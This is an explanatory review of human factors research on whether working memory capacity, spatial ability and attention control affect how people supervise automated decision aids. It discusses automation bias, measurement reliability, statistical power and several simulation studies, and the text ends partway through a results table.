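# Working memory, spatial ability and the supervision of automated decision aids

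## What supervising an automated aid demands, and how a trait can matter

An automated decision aid gathers or ranks information, or recommends an action, while a person remains responsible for the decision. Examples include car navigation, image guidance for surgeons and fault diagnosis in control rooms. Researchers in human factors psychology, the study of how people work with technical systems, have mostly studied how such aids affect the average operator. But one operator can catch an aid's mistakes while another with the same training follows them.

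Some researchers have tried to explain that difference by mental abilities, chiefly working memory capacity (how well a person keeps information available while processing something else) and spatial ability (skill at mentally rotating objects or reorienting oneself in space). If these abilities predict who gains from an aid and who is misled by it, that could be a reason to give different operators different automation, but a correlation between test scores and performance is not enough to justify doing so.

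### Diagnosing a fault with an aid

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. Then an alarm comes on and a clock starts. The student has to work out which of nine malfunctions has occurred, send the matching repair order, and control the affected subsystem by hand for the minute the repair takes. At the same time, the student has to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

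Most of the students had an aid that displayed a diagnosis when the alarm came on. Some versions also listed the actions to take. The students could check the diagnosis against the raw data by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which opened that reading for ten seconds. Simple faults took two readings to confirm, and harder ones took three or four. The hardest also required the student to intervene in the system, because the readings alone fitted two possible diagnoses. Checking therefore used time that the other jobs also needed, and the first reading could disappear before the student opened the last one.

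The aid came in three versions. The simplest gave a diagnosis and left the student to plan and carry out the response. This is information automation, which collects, filters or highlights information and leaves the choice to the operator, although a diagnosis is a borderline case because it nearly determines the repair. The second version also listed the actions for the student to carry out. This is decision automation, which recommends or selects a course of action. The third version listed the actions and carried them out itself once the student had confirmed them. Researchers call the amount of work an aid does its degree of automation, which rises from information automation to decision automation and execution.

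An automation failure happens when the aid gives wrong advice, misses an event or stops working. Manzey and colleagues staged two such failures in an experiment with students. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and the students worked without it in the last block. While the aid was right, the students who had it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for a group working by hand. When it was wrong, 18 of 42 followed it. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. The aided students had heard in advance that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

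Complacency is checking an aid less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is following an aid's wrong advice, or missing an event because the aid did not flag it. Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis sent the repair order without opening all the readings they needed, so complacency may have caused their automation bias. But the other 11 followed the diagnosis after opening every reading they needed, including the evidence against it.

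The log of mouse clicks may help explain why. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, while those who caught the error spent longer. Careful reading may have exposed the contradiction, or students may just as easily have slowed down after noticing it. Either way, counting how often operators check misses a good part of the problem, because what they do with the readings also matters.

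### The lumberjack pattern

Researchers call the usual trade-off between the benefits and costs of automation the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation helps more while it works but does more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence, a pooled analysis of 18 studies, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell. However, performance after a failure got worse, and so did situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the task environment, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The proposed explanation is that an operator who does less of the work knows less about its current state, and so has more catching up to do when the aid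 fails.

Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids for pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane. One aid told pilots where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids increased the number of correct responses when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Inaccurate advice did more damage when it came with a recommendation.

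The capsule experiment fits less well. The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43% with the diagnosis alone, 50% with the list of actions and 36% with the version that did everything. With 14 students in each group, those figures do not differ reliably. The expected drawback did appear when the aid was withdrawn, though the researchers call the signs of it weak. Students who had used the two simpler versions controlled the oxygen level better than at the start, as expected after hours of practice, while those who had used the version that did everything controlled it slightly worse.

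A more serious doubt is whether the pattern holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

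Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a fair test, because a plant valve failed in the simulator while the computerised procedure system helping the crews kept working. One would expect a working aid that supports fault management to help with a fault. They also objected that, to measure situation awareness, crews were asked which plant parameters were important, when they should have been asked what state those parameters were in. The study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they had more trouble keeping track of the process as automation increased.

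The point about the valve seems the most damaging, because a study in which the aid never errs provides little evidence about what happens when it does. The same caution applies to *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.). It found that perceived workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during disruptions as well as in normal running, but those disruptions were not necessarily failures of the aid.

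Still, the critics are right, as their opponents concede, that the 18 pooled studies included few real operators in realistic settings. In a separate reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory results would not apply to complex systems even in principle. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, also points out that the evidence for the classical effects comes only from trained operators in bounded domains, and that nobody yet knows whether the effects carry over to the untrained public using generative AI.

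This dispute matters for individual differences because, if an aid's failures do little harm to expert crews' performance, a trait has little effect to increase or reduce. Nearly all the laboratory evidence on traits comes from tasks more like the space capsule than the nuclear plant.

### What the abilities might contribute

When an alarm sounds and a diagnosis appears on the screen, a student who wants to check it opens the tank level, remembers that number, opens the flow meter, and compares the two readings with what the proposed fault should produce. Ideally, the student also compares them with what another fault would produce. During this process, the icon appears and the student has to click it. These demands seem to tax working memory capacity most directly, and they resemble the complex span tasks usually used to test it, which alternate items to remember with a distracting task.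 A student who forgets the first number has to open the reading again or trust the aid. Lower capacity could therefore make checks so laborious that people skip them, or leave people unable to put together the readings they have looked at. The behavior of the 11 students who opened everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis is at least compatible with the second possibility.

Spatial ability matters less in the capsule, but it should matter where the raw data are maps and camera views. Someone supervising a ground robot sees through its camera, which faces whichever way the robot does, and has to match that view to a map with north at the top. To check a route proposed by the aid, the supervisor has to work out whether an obstacle on the left of the camera picture lies on that route. A person who finds it hard to mentally rotate the view to match the map may well accept the route.

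Attention control is the ability to direct attention to a goal and resist distraction. It would help at a different moment, when an operator who has been busy with the carbon dioxide log needs to return to a display that nothing is prompting them to check. Psychologists dispute how far span tests measure memory and how far they measure attention control. The distinction matters for display design because a display that keeps old readings visible would reduce the load on memory but do little for an operator who never looks at it.

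These are reasons to expect an effect, but not always in the same direction. A capable operator may gain less from good advice because they would probably have got the answer right anyway. An operator who finds checking difficult may benefit greatly from good advice, but their performance may also suffer greatly when the advice is wrong.

### Predictors, moderators and crossovers

The claim that working memory matters for automation use can mean three things. The trait may be a predictor, meaning that people with higher capacity perform better with or without an aid. It may be a moderator, meaning that it changes the size of the aid's benefit or cost. Or it may show a crossover interaction, in which the best form of automation for people high on the trait is not the best form for people low on it, and only this pattern shows that different people need different automation.

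This logic comes from the psychologist Lee Cronbach. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach (1957) complained that experimenters looked for the one best treatment and ignored differences between people, while testers measured those differences and took the treatment for granted. Cronbach used "treatment" to mean anything an institution can vary, such as a teaching method or a job assignment, so an automated aid would count. He proposed plotting the benefit of each treatment against people's aptitude and comparing the lines. If one line is higher at every level of aptitude, everyone should get that treatment, and the aptitude test is useless for deciding who gets what, even though it may predict performance well. Assigning people to different treatments helps only if the lines cross. Psychologists now call these patterns aptitude-treatment interactions.

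Cronbach's illustration was a study from Vienna in which some children watched a film about a boy and a toy elephant at the zoo while others read the text of its soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same in the two groups, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. If the spread of scores was similar in both groups, the lines relating test scores to learning must cross near the middle, with the film better for high scorers and the text better for low scorers. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed this.

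An invented example shows how one of the three claims can be true of an aid while another is false. Suppose that operators with low scores on a complex span task ("low-span") and operators with high scores ("high-span") do the same job, which is scored out of 100.

| Invented figures | Low-span operators | High-span operators |
|---|---|---|
| Score unaided | 60 | 75 |
| Score with right advice | 85 | 90 |
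| Score with wrong advice | 35 | 65 |
| Gain from right advice | 25 | 15 |
| Loss from wrong advice | 25 | 10 |
| Reliability at which the aid breaks even | 50% | 40% |
| Average gain at 80% reliability | 15 | 10 |

Span is a predictor here because the high-span group scores higher in every condition. It is also a moderator because wrong advice lowers the low-span group's score by 25 points and the high-span group's by 10. Someone who saw only that result might well conclude that low-span operators should not have the aid.

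Whether that is right depends on how the gains compare with the losses. If the aid is right a proportion *r* of the time, the low-span group averages 85*r* + 35(1 − *r*), which equals its unaided score of 60 when *r* is 0.5. The high-span group averages 90*r* + 65(1 − *r*), which equals its unaided score of 75 when *r* is 0.4. An aid breaks even when its reliability equals the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from right advice. At 80% reliability the low-span group averages 75 and the high-span group 85, so both do better with the aid and should have it. The low-span group gains more overall, 15 points against 10, even though wrong advice hurts it more.

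In these figures, there is a crossover between 40% and 50% reliability, where the aid helps high-span operators and harms low-span ones. Few organisations would install an aid that is wrong more often than it is right, but the crossover can occur at more realistic levels of reliability if errors are serious. If each point lost to wrong advice counts five times as much as a point gained, as it might where a mistake means firing on a friendly aircraft, then at 80% reliability the low-span group comes out 5 points behind on balance and the high-span group 2 points ahead. Whether there is a crossover therefore depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious its errors are, as well as on the operators. The calculations also assume that people respond to right and wrong advice in the same way whatever the aid's reliability, which is doubtful, since operators who have seen an aid fail tend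 to check it more.

Near-perfect scores can also make such results hard to interpret. In the capsule experiment, nearly everyone with a working aid got nearly every diagnosis right, which left little room for any trait to show an effect. Differences between people then appear mainly when the aid fails. That may reflect a special link between the trait and coping with failure, or it may only mean that failures are the one part of the task hard enough to separate people. Cronbach made a similar point about ability tests, which become less useful as engineers make a job easier for everyone.

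Most proposals for fitting automation to people concern a choice between two aids, which requires a higher standard of proof. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second aid only highlights the relevant readings, and that at its usual reliability low-span operators average 70 with it and high-span operators 88. With the first aid, which gives a recommendation, they averaged 75 and 85. The low-span group does better with the recommendation and the high-span group with the highlighting, so there is a case for giving them different aids. If the low-span group averaged 80 with the highlighting instead of 70, there would be no such case, because both groups would do better with the highlighting, even though they would still gain different amounts from it.

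In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) reviewed the popular idea that pupils learn best from teaching matched to their style. To support it, they argued, an experiment must sort people by the trait, assign them at random to different teaching methods, give everyone the same final test, and show that the method that works best for one group is not the one that works best for the other. They found plenty of evidence that people have preferences and differ in specific aptitudes, but almost none of this interaction between trait and method. Few studies in the very large literature had used a design that could reveal it. An equivalent experiment for automation would give at least two forms of aid to people high and low on the trait, and score them both when the aid is right and when it is wrong.

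## How working memory and spatial ability are measured

An experiment of that kind starts by testing every participant for the trait, so its conclusions can only be as reliable as the test. Automation researchers usually measure working memory capacity with a complex span task, which takes about 20 minutes at a computer. They measure spatial ability with puzzles that take a few minutes, and often assess attention control with only a questionnaire.

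### Span tasks

*Individual Differences in Attention Control* (Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle, 2021) illustrates a trial of operation span, one of the best-known complex span tasks. A sum such as (1 × 2) + 1 appears on the screen, and the person works it out. The next screen shows a number, and the person clicks to say whether it is the right answer. Then a letter, such as F, appears for the person to remember. A trial has two to eight of these rounds. At the end, the person sees a grid of twelve letters and clicks on the ones they were shown, in the order they appeared.

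The sums are easy and are meant to stop people from silently repeating the letters, which is how most would otherwise remember them. Someone could still repeat the letters by neglecting the sums, so researchers commonly discard the scores of anyone who gets fewer than about 85% of the sums right.

A simple span task has no such interruption. In digit span, for instance, people repeat back lists of digits, and their span is the longest list they can manage without mistakes. Psychologists relied on tests like this in early research on short-term memory, but, as Mashburn and colleagues recount, the scores poorly predicted how well people read or reason. Meredyth Daneman and Patricia Carpenter introduced the first complex span task, reading span, in 1980. People read a series of sentences and then recalled the last word of each, and the number of words they recalled strongly predicted their reading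 comprehension.

Daneman and Carpenter thought that good readers spent less effort on the sentences and so had more left to remember the words. But in 1989, Marilyn Turner and Randall Engle replaced the sentences with sums and predicted reading comprehension just as well, so reading skill was not the explanation. Simple span scores did not correlate with comprehension in their study.

Complex span tasks differ in the distracting task and in what people have to remember. *Shortened Versions*, a web page from the Engle Lab at Georgia Tech, which distributes the tests, lists four of them.

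| Test | Distracting task | What people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Operation span | Checking sums | Letters |
| Reading span | Judging sentences | Words |
| Symmetry span | Judging whether a pattern is symmetrical | Positions of squares in a grid |
| Rotation span | Mental rotation | Direction and size of arrows |

The choice of test matters here because two of the four involve spatial material. Someone who is bad at mental rotation may do badly on rotation span despite having a good memory. Researchers who used only that test could easily mistake an effect of spatial ability for an effect of working memory.

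Some researchers instead use the n-back, in which people watch a stream of items and indicate whether each one matches the item a fixed number of places earlier. When Michael Kane and colleagues compared it with operation span in 2007, the two correlated at .22 or less (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which is very low for two tests meant to measure the same thing. A result found with one test is therefore a poor guide to what the other would have shown. One possible reason for the low correlation is that people only have to recognise an item in the n-back, while in operation span they have to recall a whole list in order.

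### Scoring and reliability

The same span test can give different results depending on how researchers score it. Suppose someone tries to recall one set of three letters, one of four and one of five, and puts three letters in the right position each time. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only for perfect sets, so this person scores 3 out of 12. Partial-credit scoring counts every letter in the right position, so they score 9 out of 12.

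A second person might get two letters right in the first set, three in the second and four in the third. That also makes nine letters, but no set is perfect, so the all-or-nothing score is 0. Partial-credit scoring treats the two people as equal, which seems fairer. It also usually gives more reliable scores because it uses the information in imperfect sets.

Reliability is how consistently a test ranks people, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can estimate it by comparing different parts of one test (internal consistency) or by testing the same people twice (retest reliability). Published figures for complex span tasks mostly fall between .70 and .90. For the automated operation span, which a computer runs and scores, the developers reported an internal consistency of .78 and a retest reliability of .83 in 2005. These figures are respectable for research on groups, but less adequate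 for deciding which aid a particular operator should have.

A reliable span score can still partly reflect abilities other than working memory. Operation span scores depend partly on arithmetic, and reading span scores partly on verbal skill, which is why Mashburn and colleagues warn against assuming that any single task can represent an ability. Averaging several span tests helps because the effects of arithmetic in one and verbal skill in another partly cancel out, so the average reflects more of what the tests share. For example, if three span tests each correlate .60 with the others, their average measures what they share with a reliability of about .82.

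*The Many Facets of Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity* (Unsworth, 2016) reports that single working memory tests correlate about .45 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while the common factor behind several tests correlates about .72. Random error probably explains only part of the gap. If all the tests had a reliability of .80, error alone would reduce .72 to about .58. The rest of the gap presumably comes from features specific to each test. This comparison is rough because the two correlations come from different reviews.

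The correlation of .72 means that working memory capacity and fluid intelligence share about half their variation. If people with high span scores supervise an aid better in an experiment that did not test reasoning, researchers cannot tell whether the advantage came from memory in particular.

Unsworth argues that memory also has several components, and that span scores combine how many items a person can keep in mind at once (about four), how well the person's attention keeps them there, and how well the person can retrieve an item that is no longer in mind. Two operators could therefore have the same low score for different reasons and might need different help.

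Three full-length span tests take about an hour, which is a lot to add to an experiment that already includes training and several sessions with an aid. The Engle Lab therefore offers two kinds of shortened test. One keeps all the list lengths but lets researchers run one or two blocks of trials instead of the usual three. The other has two blocks and omits the longest lists, which may make it harder to distinguish among people with the best memories. Researchers with only 20 minutes would probably do better to run one block from each of three tests than all three blocks of operation span.

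### Two tests of spatial ability

In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) gave 30 people the two spatial tests most common in research on automation. The participants then supervised a simulated convoy with varying amounts of help from a software agent.

The Cube Comparison Test dates from 1962 or earlier. Each item shows two drawings of a cube with letters or other marks on its faces, and the person decides whether they could be the same cube in different positions. The test has 21 pairs and a three-minute limit, which allows less than nine seconds a pair. The score is the number right minus the number wrong, so guessing on every pair would give a score of zero on average. Unanswered pairs don't affect the score.

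In the Spatial Orientation Test, the left side of the screen shows a pilot's view of a building with a parking lot on each side and a dot in one of the lots. The right side shows a map with the plane on it, showing which way it is flying. The person must say whether the dot is in the north, south, east or west lot. This is easy when the plane is flying north, because the view lines up with the map, but when it is flying south, a dot on the pilot's left is in the east lot. The test has 32 items and no time limit.

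Wright and colleagues scored this second test in an odd way, dividing the average response time by the number of correct answers, so a lower score is better. A careful person who takes six seconds per item and gets 30 right scores 0.20. Someone who clicks at random once a second will get about 8 right, since there are four possible answers, and score about 0.13, which counts as better. Few volunteers probably behave like that, but the example shows how strongly the formula rewards speed. Mistakes have little effect by comparison, since getting 29 right instead of 30 makes the score only about 3% worse. Reporting speed and accuracy separately would avoid the problem.

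The two tests also involve different skills, and a person can be good at one and mediocre at the other. In the cube test, people imagine an object turning, while in the parking-lot test they imagine themselves facing another way, which changes what is on their left and right. Someone matching a robot's camera view to a map mainly needs the second skill, which psychologists call perspective-taking.

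The tests don't separate the skills cleanly, because people can solve the same item in different ways. A person who finds it hard to imagine sitting in the plane could mentally turn the map instead. *Effects of Spatial Ability on Multi-robot Control Tasks* cites research by Mary Hegarty and David Waller that found this problem in most spatial tests. Chien, Wang and Lewis chose a test that seemed less prone to it for their own study in that paper, in which people searched for victims with a team of robots.

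On that test, people see a drawing of seven objects. For each question, they imagine standing at one object and facing a second, and draw an arrow towards a third. They have five minutes for twelve questions and may not turn the booklet. Chien and colleagues scored the test by subtracting the arrows' average error in degrees from 180, so that a higher score is better.

They too call this the Spatial Orientation Test. Two papers on supervising robots therefore report results from a test of that name, but in one paper people choose between four compass points and a high score is bad, while in the other they draw angles and a high score is good. A reader who saw only the correlations could get the direction of the effect backwards.

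The term "spatial ability" can be just as misleading within a single paper. In the abstract of their report, Wright and colleagues describe people with high spatial ability doing worse at the highest level of automation. But they formed the groups for that comparison from the orientation test alone. The cube test divided people differently, with 13 in the low group and 17 in the high group instead of 15 in each. Until somebody shows that such a finding also holds for mental rotation, it is safer to treat it as a finding about reorienting oneself.

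### A questionnaire about attention

Before the spatial tests, Wright and colleagues' participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire on how well they focus and shift their attention. The items include "I can quickly switch from one task to another" and statements about working in noisy surroundings or taking notes while listening. People answer each with "almost never", "sometimes", "often" or "always". Researchers call the result perceived attentional control because people are rating their own attention.

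The questionnaire has an internal consistency of .88, which is higher than that of some span tests, but this only means that people answer similar questions in similar ways. Someone who wrongly believes that they concentrate well will say so throughout. People also have different standards of comparison. An air traffic controller and a librarian might both say that they "often" cope with interruptions and mean very different things.

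A performance test avoids these problems by recording how fast and accurately people respond when something distracts them. Wright and colleagues did not give one, so there is no way to tell whether their high scorers had better attention or were just more confident. The difference matters for automation because a confident operator may be more willing to overrule an aid, whether or not they have noticed anything wrong.

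### What weak measures and small samples do to the results

Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose a trait truly correlates .50 with how well people catch an aid's errors. If the test of the trait has a reliability of .80 and the measure of performance has a reliability of .60, the expected observed correlation is .50 × √(.80 × .60), or about .35.

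The reliability of the performance measure may be lower than .60. In the space capsule experiment, each student with an aid received one wrong diagnosis and either followed it or didn't. A single pass or fail is a crude measure of a person's tendency to be misled, however accurate the memory test is.

Measurement error is a bigger problem when a trait is tested as a moderator, because the test depends on how much each person's performance changes with the aid. That change is the difference between two scores, so it contains the errors of both. If each score has a reliability of .80 and the two correlate .60, their difference has a reliability of only .50. A true correlation of .50 between the trait and the change would then appear as about .32 if the trait test also had a reliability of .80.

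The choice of participants can reduce correlations further. Mashburn and colleagues call small samples and restricted ranges of ability "fatal" to this kind of research, and blame them for many failures to repeat their laboratory's results. University students vary less in ability than the general public. If their span scores were 60% as spread out as the public's, a correlation of .50 in the public would be about .33 among students. The same could happen with professional operators, because their employers have rejected the weakest applicants.

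Many researchers then weaken their results again by splitting the sample at the median and comparing a "high" group with a "low" group, as Wright and colleagues did for all three tests. If scores follow a normal curve, the split multiplies the correlation by about .80, so .40 becomes .32. It treats a person just above the median as equal to the top scorer and as categorically different from a person just below the median. This reduces statistical power about as much as discarding a third of the participants.

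Dividing people into low and high scorers is also unstable. With a retest reliability of .80, about one person in five would switch groups if they took the test again. Because the dividing line depends on who took part, a "low" scorer in one study could be a "high" scorer in the next. Keeping the full range of scores and fitting a line through them avoids all of these problems and has no drawback.

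With the reliabilities above, a true correlation of .50 shrinks to .35, and a median split reduces it further, to about .28. In a sample of 30, a correlation has to reach about .36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so an experiment of that size would miss the effect about two times out of three. An experiment with 60 people would still miss it more than four times in ten.

Those figures are for a simple relation between a trait and performance, and it is much harder to show that the relation differs between two aids. If span correlates .40 with performance for 30 people using one aid and .10 for 30 people using another, the experiment has only about a 22% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 150 people with each aid. Giving everyone both aids, as Wright and colleagues did with their levels of automation, can improve the odds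 because each person serves as their own comparison. But it does not add people to the comparison of traits, which in their study was still between two groups of 15.

A significant result from such a small experiment is likely to be an exaggeration. In the example with two aids, the true correlations differ by .30, but the difference becomes significant only when the observed gap reaches about .50, as with correlations of .40 and −.11. Researchers could even conclude that a good memory is a handicap with the second aid, when it actually helps slightly. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated ones.

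The number of comparisons also raises the risk of a chance finding. Wright and colleagues examined four traits (the two spatial abilities, perceived attentional control and experience with video games) and four main outcomes (targets found, false alarms, situation awareness and workload). That makes 16 possible interactions with the level of automation, before counting the eye-tracking data. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result. The tests are not independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Even so, an unexpected interaction in a sample of 30 needs to be tested in a second experiment, with the prediction recorded in advance, before anyone designs an aid around it.

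## Air defence simulations: the first evidence for working memory

Much of the early research linking working memory to automated aids came from Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at George Mason University in Virginia, and a few colleagues. Their participants usually supervised several unmanned aircraft and engaged enemy targets in a simulated air defence task. An automated aid sent them text messages through a chat window. In some experiments it offered advice, and in others it attacked targets itself and reported what it had done. The researchers varied how busy the operator was (the task load) and either the reliability of the aid's messages or the amount of work the aid did.

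Working memory could plausibly matter a lot here. To use a message about an enemy's position, the operator has to remember it while finishing what they were doing, and a second message may arrive before they have acted on the first.

### Span and performance

De Visser, Shaw, Mohamed-Ameen and Parasuraman published an early result from this task in *Modeling Human-Automation Team Performance in Networked Systems* (2010). Leidheiser, in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (2016), summarises the finding as better performance by people with greater working memory capacity. In a later genetics paper, *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues write instead that capacity predicted how effectively people used the automation. The first description makes capacity a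 predictor of performance, while the second suggests that it is a moderator.

*Statistical modelling of networked human-automation performance using working memory capacity* (Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence for the second description. Task load and message quality both affected how well single operators performed, but the size of these effects depended on the operator's working memory capacity, which makes capacity a moderator. All four researchers who wrote the 2010 paper were among the six who wrote this one, and the two papers may well draw on the same experiment, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

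The Human-Automation Interaction Lab at George Mason calls working memory a "strong mediator" in its account of this research, which is probably a slip. A mediator is a step in a causal chain, so task load would have to change a person's working memory capacity, which would then change their performance. But a span test measures a fairly stable trait, which ten busy minutes of simulated air defence shouldn't alter.

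Ahmed and colleagues mainly wanted to predict how a given operator would perform under given conditions, and compared three statistical methods for doing so. Linear regression, which fits straight lines, was reliable for conditions close to those in the experiment. Gaussian processes, which fit flexible curves, were better at predicting performance in untested conditions, such as a larger number of aircraft. Bayesian networks, which link variables by probabilities, can also estimate someone's working memory capacity from their performance. All three methods could help a designer plan for a range of users, but a model can predict scores well even if there is no crossover.

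In *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014) gave the task to two-person teams, with two levels of task load and three levels of aid reliability. The partners used the chat window to talk to each other as well as to receive the aid's messages. Each partner took verbal and spatial span tests. Performance fell as task load rose, but less when the aid was reliable. The team's average spatial working memory predicted performance better than the other measures of the team's memory did.

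This result shows that spatial working memory predicts how well teams do overall, but not that it is a moderator. The best of several predictors can still be modest, and it will tend to look stronger than it is, because chance partly determines which measure ranks first.

It is also unclear how much of the result reflects memory and how much reflects spatial ability, since the task was largely about where things were. For example, teams that sent more messages about enemy locations did better. So did teams whose messages showed more rapport, while teams that used more words did worse. The average also doesn't show how a team is made up, since two middling partners can have the same average as one excellent partner and one poor one.

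McKendrick and colleagues suggested using tests of spatial working memory to help choose operators and teams. A trait that predicts only overall performance can be good enough for that purpose. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) later examined a similar idea by pooling correlations from earlier research.

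### When the aid does too much or too little

The aid in these experiments could be unhelpful because its messages were unreliable. In *Individual performance markers and working memory predict supervisory control proficiency*, Saqer and Parasuraman (2014) instead studied the problem of an aid that gives the wrong amount of help. They were interested in adaptive automation, which adjusts how much it does, ideally doing more when the operator is busy and less when things are quiet. Participants did the air defence task at low and high task load, with no, low or high automation. The aid attacked targets on its own and announced its actions by text.

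Working memory span did not predict overall performance, contrary to the earlier findings. But when the level of automation was a poor match for the task load, high-span operators coordinated with the aid better than low-span operators. Memory might help because an operator who forgets which targets the aid has announced could waste effort on them or neglect a target that the aid isn't handling.

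If the result is right, span was a moderator but not a general predictor, the reverse of what McKendrick and colleagues reported for teams. It would also support improving the automation more than sorting operators by span. Low-span operators were at a disadvantage when the aid did too much or too little for the situation, so an aid that adjusted properly to the task load would remove the difficulty for everyone without a memory test. However, this was a specific interaction in an experiment that did not show the expected general effect, so it needs to be replicated.

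People's initial performance on the task was more informative than their span. It predicted both their later performance and how they used the automation. The more skilled operators were more prone to disuse, the neglect of an aid that could help. That fits the idea that capable people have less to gain from advice, though they may also have overestimated how well they could manage alone. An organisation that wants to predict someone's performance may therefore learn more from a short trial of the job than from a 20-minute span test of sums and letters.

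### A chime and a flicker

Haneen Saqer continued this research in a 2015 doctoral dissertation, *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory Constraints on Automation Use through Interface Redesign*. In the first of its two studies, participants took tests of working memory capacity, simple memory span and controlled attention. They then did the air defence task with varying workload and varying help from the automation, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

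The test scores correlated with performance on the main task but did not predict how much people used the automation. The only measure related to use was the average percentage of a person's fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something) that fell on the automation's message window.

This is close to the opposite of what Saqer and Parasuraman had found a year earlier, when span failed to predict performance but did predict appropriate use under some conditions. The findings on use may not contradict each other, because an operator who accepts every message uses the aid a lot, but appropriate use sometimes means ignoring it. The findings on performance are harder to reconcile. The two experiments used the same kind of task and came from the same university, yet only one found that people with more working memory did the job better. Sampling error could easily produce that difference if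 the true correlation is modest.

Saqer reasoned that if people who looked at the messages more also used the automation more, drawing their eyes to the messages might increase use. The second study therefore added a chime and a visual flicker to the message window. The average percentage of fixations on the window did not rise, and people used the automation less than before. Parasuraman and Victor Riley had warned in 1997 that automation can change people's behaviour in ways its designers did not intend, and Saqer took this result as an example. The alerts may have been a nuisance at busy moments, or made the aid seem like one more thing to attend to.

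Despite the dissertation's title, the new display did little to relieve working memory. An operator who hears a chime knows that a message has arrived, but still has to remember what it said. A display that marked on the map every target the aid had already engaged would have been a more direct test. Span had not predicted automation use in the first study, so there was no gap in use between high- and low-span operators for the redesign to narrow. The two groups did differ in performance on the main task, but nothing in these results suggests that the chime and flicker reduced that difference.

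The second study also did not settle whether looking at the messages leads people to use the aid, because the alerts did not increase looking. The original correlation could just as well mean that people looked at the messages because they had already decided to rely on the aid.

Saqer also found, unexpectedly, that short-term memory predicted performance on the main task. Simple span tests usually predict complex thinking poorly, as the early research on reading showed. Perhaps much of the memory work in air defence is simple, such as holding a short message in mind for a few seconds. Alternatively, performance may depend on attention, which Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, propose as the mechanism underlying cognitive abilities in general.

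### A gene and bad advice

The group's clearest evidence that some people resist wrong advice better than others came from a study of genetic differences that did not measure working memory. Parasuraman and colleagues compared people with different variants of the DBH gene, which codes for dopamine beta-hydroxylase, an enzyme that converts dopamine into noradrenaline in the brain. People whose variants produce little enzyme activity should have more dopamine relative to noradrenaline. Both chemicals affect the prefrontal cortex, a region important for working memory, and the group had previously linked one of the variants to performance on a simple test of spatial working memory, but not on a test of spatial attention.

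The researchers had genetic data on 795 people and selected 100 young adults from among them. Fifty had two copies of the low-activity variant at each of two sites in the gene, and the other 50 had two copies of the high-activity variant at each site. Leaving out everyone in between makes any difference between the groups easier to detect, but also makes the gene look more important than it would be in an ordinary group of operators.

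The participants did a simulated command-and-control task. A map showed three enemy units, six friendly artillery units, three friendly battalions and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to choose which artillery unit should attack which enemy. The battalions could not attack, and an enemy had to be within 20 km of the artillery unit. The right answer was the closest pair, with distance from the headquarters breaking any tie. Three enemies and six artillery units make 18 possible pairs, so someone working unaided had to remember the best pair so far while judging others by eye.

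The aid recommended a pair, such as "E2-A3" for the second enemy and the third artillery unit, so it counts as decision automation. Clicking a button marked "Information" displayed the distances between the recommended units and the headquarters, which allowed only a partial check of the recommendation. If the aid recommended a pair 12 km apart when another pair was 7 km apart, the button would show the 12 km, but the person would still have to find the closer pair on the map.

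Everyone first did 50 trials without the aid and then 50 with an aid that was always right. In the last 200 trials, the aid was right 80% of the time, so it gave 40 wrong recommendations. Participants had been told that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. Forty failures per person measure someone's tendency to be misled much better than the single wrong diagnosis in the space capsule experiment.

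| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid that was always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% reliable aid, right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
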